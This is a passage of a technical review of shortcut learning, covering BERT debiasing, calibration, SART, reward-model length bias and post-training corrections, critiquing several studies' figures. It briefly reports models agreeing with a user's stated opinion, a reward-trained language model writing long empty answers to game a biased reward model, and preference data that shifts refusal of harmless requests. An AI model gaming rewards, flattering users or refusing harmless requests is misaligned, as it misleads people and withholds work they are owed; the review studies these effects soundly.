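Confidence regularization retrains all of BERT's 110 million parameters, whereas a new final layer for three labels has about 2,300. On tasks like Waterbirds, retraining the whole model looks unnecessary for anyone with a small balanced dataset. The chest X-ray recalibration changed even less, adjusting only the model's outputs.

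Suppression methods still have an advantage when no such dataset exists, since they need only a shortcut score. But a score can also guide the training of the final layer alone. AFR does this by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original model predicts poorly. Hill and colleagues attribute its success to the better group balance this creates.

This is less certain for HANS. The studies of last-layer retraining used MultiNLI with negation groups, where the gains were smaller than on images, and they didn't test product of experts or confidence regularization. Standard BERT's accuracy on the misleading overlap items also varies widely with the random seed, so some runs may represent word order much better than others. A direct test would train only the final layer of a standard BERT on the softened targets and compare it with the fully retrained student on HANS. If the two scored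 about the same, retraining the other layers would have added little.

Mendelson and Belinkov checked whether suppression teaches BERT more about language by probing for nine properties, such as the tense of a sentence and whether its subject is singular or plural. Average compression rose from 1.83 to 1.96 for the subject's number and from 2.38 to 2.52 for tense. These changes were far smaller than the change for overlap, and most of the changes across the nine properties were within the variation between runs. The properties are general and may not include the specific knowledge HANS requires, but there is little sign in these results that suppression produces a much better representation of grammar.

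### Why better calibration proves little

Lower confidence on shortcut examples can make a model's probabilities more accurate, as confidence regularization did on MultiNLI. It is tempting to take this as a sign that the model relies less on the shortcut. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

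$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

This formula does not depend on why the model gave an answer. Dividing all the logits by the same constant can greatly reduce the error of an overconfident model without changing any of its answers.

BERT wasn't unusual in combining a very low error on news topics with heavy reliance on shortcut words. Bihani and Rayz found the same in all five of their models. A model could still misclassify an article when those words were misleading. For example, one classified a report on the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news.

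Their more general finding, that better-calibrated models use more shortcuts, is less well supported. On question classification, BERT relied on shortcut words the most and was also the worst calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.39. Some of the errors on tasks with two labels also look implausible. DeBERTa, another of the five models, had an error of 0.47 on movie reviews with an F1 score of about 95%, which would mean that it gave nearly all its correct answers a probability barely above 50%. The calculation may have used the probability of the positive label instead of the predicted one. The news results don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that a well-calibrated model can still rely heavily on shortcuts.

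Sometimes a model is well calibrated because it uses the shortcut. The network that learned only "not" and stopped at a confidence of 0.90 has a calibration error of 0 on data like its training set. Suppose another model compares the sentences and is right 92% of the time with a confidence of 0.97, so its error is 0.05. Choosing between them by calibration error on this data would select the first model, which never compares the sentences. If "not" goes with contradiction only 10% of the time in new data, the first model's error rises to 0.80, while the second's stays at 0.05.

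## Large language models: fine-tuning, reasoning data and reward models

A large language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Choosing each token is a classification over the whole vocabulary, trained with the same softmax and cross-entropy as BERT's three labels, so the gradient on each logit is still $p_i - y_i$. The shortcut degree is harder to adapt, because a bias-only model that can predict "contradiction" from the word "not" can hardly predict a page of worked mathematics. In such an answer, the shortcut may also affect only the last few tokens.

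### Shortcuts in models from 2024 and 2025

Larger models still follow shortcuts. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, whether worked mathematics solutions were correct. Each prompt ended with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Without fine-tuning on the task, nearly all of the models' apparent skill came from agreeing with the user. Their average AUROC was 0.948 when the opinions were mostly right, 0.113 when they were mostly wrong, and 0.549, barely above chance, when the opinions were unrelated to the truth.

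Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for a less visible shortcut, the grammatical pattern of a question. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same sequence of parts of speech, and a model answered "France" to both. The team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 statements in which each kind of fact had its own pattern. Accuracy was 92–94% with the usual pattern and 40–51% with a pattern from another kind of fact. Neither larger size nor earlier instruction tuning prevented the drop.

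That experiment is weaker evidence of a flaw than it looks. All the statements said only that two things were related, so it was reasonable to use the pattern as the main clue to whether the answer should be a person's birthplace or occupation. The tests on models that the team had not fine-tuned are more relevant. On natural language inference, accuracy fell from 61% to 46% for OLMo-2 7B when the wording followed another task's pattern, but only from 84% to 81% for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the shortcut in GPT-4o on a sentiment task.

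Surface phrases may affect confidence too. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, collected reasoning text from seven open models, including Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and used regression to predict each model's confidence from its phrases. "Options hmm" was associated with higher confidence and "make mistake" with lower. Telling the models to avoid five confidence-raising phrases reduced calibration error in six of the seven, for example from 0.329 to 0.205 in Qwen2.5. But telling them to use those phrases also reduced the error in five, so the extra instruction may have mattered more than the phrases it named.

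All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small by current standards, so the results don't show how strongly the leading models of late 2026 follow the same cues. The problem also affects actions as well as answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn to call a tool because of a cue in the prompt, whether or not they need the tool.

### SART: scoring a solution by its gradient

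Shortcut-aware reasoning training, or SART, avoids the need for a bias-only model. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, score each training example by how it would change the main model. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of example $s$ with respect to all the model's parameters, and $g_V$ the average gradient on a small validation set that rewards correct reasoning. The score uses two quantities:

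$$A(s) = \cos(g_s, g_V), \qquad R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \|\nabla \ell_t\|}{\sum_{t} \|\nabla \ell_t\|}$$

$A$ is positive if a small training step on the example would also reduce the validation loss. $R$ is the share of the gradient that comes from the tokens of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it. With the settings Cao and colleagues chose, the score and the example's weight in the loss are

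$$S(s) = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A(s)) + \max(0,\ R(s) - 0.5), \qquad w(s) = e^{-3S(s)}$$

An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.17. An example with $A = 0$ and $R = 0.4$ neither helps nor harms on the validation set, but its weight still drops to 0.41.

SART also changes the gradients themselves. It halves the part from the answer tokens where $R$ is above 0.5, and removes the part along $g_V$ where $A$ is below 0.3. These are the average results on three tasks:

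| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9 | 19.0 |
| Group DRO | 73.5 | 36.0 |
| Removing confident examples | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| SART, weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| SART, gradient changes only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| SART, full | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The full method's lead is large, but the experiment is weak evidence about large language models. The network has 3.2 million parameters, far fewer than BERT, and each task has 2,000 artificial training examples. In one task the model decides whether $a + b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether $a$ is at least 5. The shortcut rule supplies 70% of the training labels, even where it is wrong. For 7 + 1, most training labels would be "yes", even though the sum is only 8. A shortcut example in the usual sense has a correct label, so this setup is closer to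 learning from wrong labels with the help of a clean reference set.

The reference set also gives the method a lot of information about the true rule. All 500 of its examples follow that rule, as do about 600 of the training labels. If $a$ and $b$ are single digits, as the thresholds suggest, there are only 100 possible pairs, and 500 random examples would include nearly all of them. None of the eleven competing methods simply trains on the reference examples, which would be the obvious control.

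The accuracy column doesn't measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary data either, because the test labels all follow the true rule. If the digits are evenly distributed, the two rules disagree on a quarter of the sums. On data labelled like the training set, the shortcut rule would then be right 92.5% of the time and the true rule 82.5%, so a model that learned the true rule perfectly would have in-distribution accuracy ten points lower than one that followed the shortcut.

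The paper's results are also inconsistent. In its comparison of settings, the chosen values give 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% where the shortcut misleads, but elsewhere the paper reports 92.5% and 87.9%. Even the lower figures beat every competitor, but the settings appear to be identical, so the gap of nearly 14 points where the shortcut misleads makes the size of the gain uncertain.

### The projection can remove the helpful direction

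For every example with $A(s)$ below 0.3, SART replaces the gradient with

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\|g_V\|^2}\, g_V$$

This subtracts the component of $g_s$ along $g_V$. Cao and colleagues call this component harmful, but they define $g_V$ as the gradient whose step improves reasoning on the validation set, so the component is harmful only when it points opposite to $g_V$.

In a model with two parameters and $g_V = (1, 0)$, an example with gradient $(-0.2, 0.98)$ would raise the validation loss, and the projection rightly changes the gradient to $(0, 0.98)$. An example with gradient $(0.2, 0.98)$ would lower the validation loss, but its alignment of 0.2 is below the threshold, so the projection also changes its gradient to $(0, 0.98)$ and removes the component that made it useful. An example just above the threshold keeps that component in full.

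This could affect many examples. Cao and colleagues report that the alignments of examples without the shortcut cluster evenly around zero, so about half of them should be slightly positive, and most of those should be below 0.3. The projection may still help overall, because the more numerous shortcut examples tend to have negative alignments. But with the gradient changes alone, the average alignment was −0.14, worse than the −0.08 of standard training. Projecting only when $A(s)$ is negative would avoid the damage and keep the benefit.

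### Reward models

Suppression fits reward models more naturally. A reward model gives each answer a number, and a language model then trains to write answers that get higher numbers. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody has marked one as better. If $m$ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the usual loss is

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

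This is two-label cross-entropy with $m$ as the margin, so here too the push to widen the margin never quite ends.

Length is the best-known shortcut. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is the chosen one 56–63% of the time, according to earlier work cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists other cues, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. A shortcut does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because the language model is trained to produce high-reward answers and can learn to write long, empty ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

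Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce length bias in reward models. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters together with a bias-only model with 560 million. For each pair of answers, the method adds the two models' margins before computing the loss. Random noise added to the bias-only model's input obscures the meaning but leaves the length visible. After training, only the main model supplies rewards. Its rewards varied much less with answer length than those of a standard reward model.

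Other methods separate shortcuts such as length from quality within the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which learns separate signals for length and quality and discards the length signal before the language model is trained. Averaging several reward models helps less, because they often share the same errors.

### Reweighting preference pairs

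Two methods from 2026 reweight the preference pairs, and their tests measure reward accuracy when style isn't misleading. Both use RM-Bench, a benchmark with short, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions of each answer. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs, so a model that scored answers only by how elaborate their style is would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong. In Normal pairs, the styles match. RewardBench 2 is a separate, general test.

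| Method and model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 67.9 → 68.0 |
| Patterning with 3 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 77.4 → 76.0 |
| Patterning with 15 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 77.4 → 73.1 |

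RM-Bench's overall score counts Easy and Hard equally, which hides the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose the better answer has the more elaborate style in 60% of pairs and the plainer style in the other 40%. Patterning with 3 targets would then lower accuracy from 69.5% to 66.8%, while Patterning with 15 targets would raise it slightly, to 70.2%. DynaCF would raise the smaller model's accuracy from 71.3% to 74.7%.

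*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to prepare versions of each chosen answer with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, it compares the original margin $m$ with the margin $m'$ after each edit. The pair's score $s$ is the average of $|m - m'|$ across the edits, plus a penalty for edits that make the model prefer the rejected answer. The pair's weight is $\max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$. For example, if the only edit removes the formatting and reduces the margin from 1.2 to 0.7, the weight is 0.5.

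Using the absolute value also reduces the weight of pairs whose margin rises after an edit. This is a drawback because the original style in those pairs was counting against the better answer, as in a counter-shortcut example.

Accuracy on the Hard part was 50.0% with constantly updated scores, 40.2% with scores computed once after a short warm-up, and 38.5% with scores computed once before training. Standard training gave 41.3%. Fixed scores did work in the BERT experiments, but they came from models that had already trained on the task, whereas an untrained reward model has no meaningful preferences to measure. DynaCF's ablation doesn't include fixed scores from a fully trained reward model, which would be a closer comparison. Model size mattered about as much as the method, since the larger model scored 49.8% on the Hard part without DynaCF.

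**Patterning.** Wang and colleagues estimate how each training pair affects the benchmark. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and compare their losses. If $\phi$ is the loss on one part of the benchmark, $\ell_z$ the loss on training pair $z$ and $L$ the average training loss, the effect of giving the pair more weight is

$$\chi_z = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_z - L)$$

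$\chi_z$ is positive when the copies that do better on a pair tend to do worse on the Hard part, so giving that pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues use these values for 74,508 pairs to calculate weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, so the drop in Easy accuracy is intended. In the version with 3 targets, about 5% of the weights are negative, and training swaps the chosen and rejected answers for those pairs.

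A severe side effect was that Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Such pairs support the length shortcut, but they also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. Restoring these pairs' weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points without reducing the gain in Hard accuracy. Reweighting by length alone was much worse than patterning and left Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, a sign that the model had learned to prefer short answers.

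Patterning takes a lot of compute, since estimating the effects took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The weights transfer to related models. Reusing them raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench favors this method, because losses on that benchmark also determined the weights.

A third option is to add informative pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects pairs of equally good answers based on how they affect the model's reliance on shortcuts. If a rule can describe the cue, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, that rule could also help find suitable pairs.

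### Correcting a model without retraining it

Wang and colleagues compare patterning with SteerRM, which switches off internal features linked to formatting while the reward model runs. SteerRM, tested on another 8-billion-parameter model, gained 10.3 points on the Hard part and lost 5.5 on the Easy part. Patterning with 15 targets gained 10.2 and lost 5.6. The models differ, but the comparison gives little reason to retrain if formatting is the only concern.

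In June 2026, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, proposed removing part of what fine-tuning had changed. For each weight matrix they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

They keep the largest 5–20% of the components and add them back to the original weights. They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and Quora questions. The accuracy gap between groups where the shortcut helps and groups where it misleads shrank by 23–68%, with a loss of less than two points of accuracy. (The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about three times.)

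The accuracy loss is small partly because all groups in the test data are the same size, so a shortcut that helps on ordinary data improves accuracy there little or not at all. On data like the training set, the loss could be much larger. Compressing the update requires no group labels, but Sun and Troitskii choose how much of it to keep by looking at the gap, and measuring the gap does require them.

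It is surprising that the shortcut would be in the smaller components, because BERT learns shortcuts early and strongly. Compression may work partly by undoing the fine-tuning. In a sentiment task with a planted marker that revealed every training label, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on balanced data from 88% to 51%, and compression raised it again only by returning the model to its original state. Keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked worse on CivilComments, so the ranking by size matters. Shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would be a useful further control.

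Matton and colleagues leave the weights alone altogether. Their method, published in October 2026, makes one copy of the input for each value $s$ of a known shortcut and averages the model's predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s)$$

In the grading task, the copies $x_s$ contain the same solution, each followed by one of three opinions. In the second task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and one copy presents the person as a man and the other as a woman. Under the independence assumption behind product of experts, changing the shortcut adds a constant to the model's logit. Averaging over the copies with equal weights then ranks the examples in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut.

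Averaging does change the probabilities, though. Suppose 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals in the training data are men, and the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 70% likely. The model would give "paralegal" a probability of 11% for the male version and 98% for the female version, which average to 54% instead of 70%. To correct this, the method can weight each copy by the probability the language model assigns to its text. A set of checks is used to determine when those weights are trustworthy.

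Matton and colleagues fine-tuned their six models on data with such a 95% shortcut. The table shows AUROC when training covered both the input text and the label:

| Task and method | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading: standard | 0.961 | 0.062 |
| Grading: averaged over edits | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Grading: retrained on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.688 |
| Occupation: standard | 0.988 | 0.271 |
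| Occupation: averaged over edits | 0.921 | 0.930 |
| Occupation: retrained on balanced data | 0.958 | 0.938 |

The drop from 0.961 to 0.725 happened because the shortcut given up was usually right, and retraining didn't prevent the drop. In the occupation task, the rest of the text is more informative, so both remedies cause a much smaller drop.

### Where training-time suppression still has a case

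Averaging over edits works only if someone can change the cue without changing the correct label. This is easy when the cue is a user's opinion, but not for the shortcuts in natural language inference. Removing "not" from "The man is not playing anything" changes the meaning, and reducing the word overlap between a hypothesis and its premise often does too. A training score doesn't require such an edit, and a weak model can provide the score even when nobody has named the shortcut.

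A correction after training also can't supply what the model failed to learn. When Matton and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels alone, averaging over edits reached an AUROC of 0.676 on the grading task, whereas models trained on balanced data reached 0.79. The shortcut had apparently kept the models exposed to it from learning as much about mathematics. Balancing differs from suppression, but both aim to make the model learn from something other than the cue.

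For reasoning text, most of the evidence comes from SART's small artificial tasks. Reward models are more promising for two reasons. Their loss is almost the same as a classifier's, and a language model may query them many times in training, so averaging over several edits for each answer would take a lot of compute. DynaCF's results suggest that reweighting can improve reward models without losing accuracy on easy pairs. Softened targets would also be simple to try, but none of these reward-model studies tests them.
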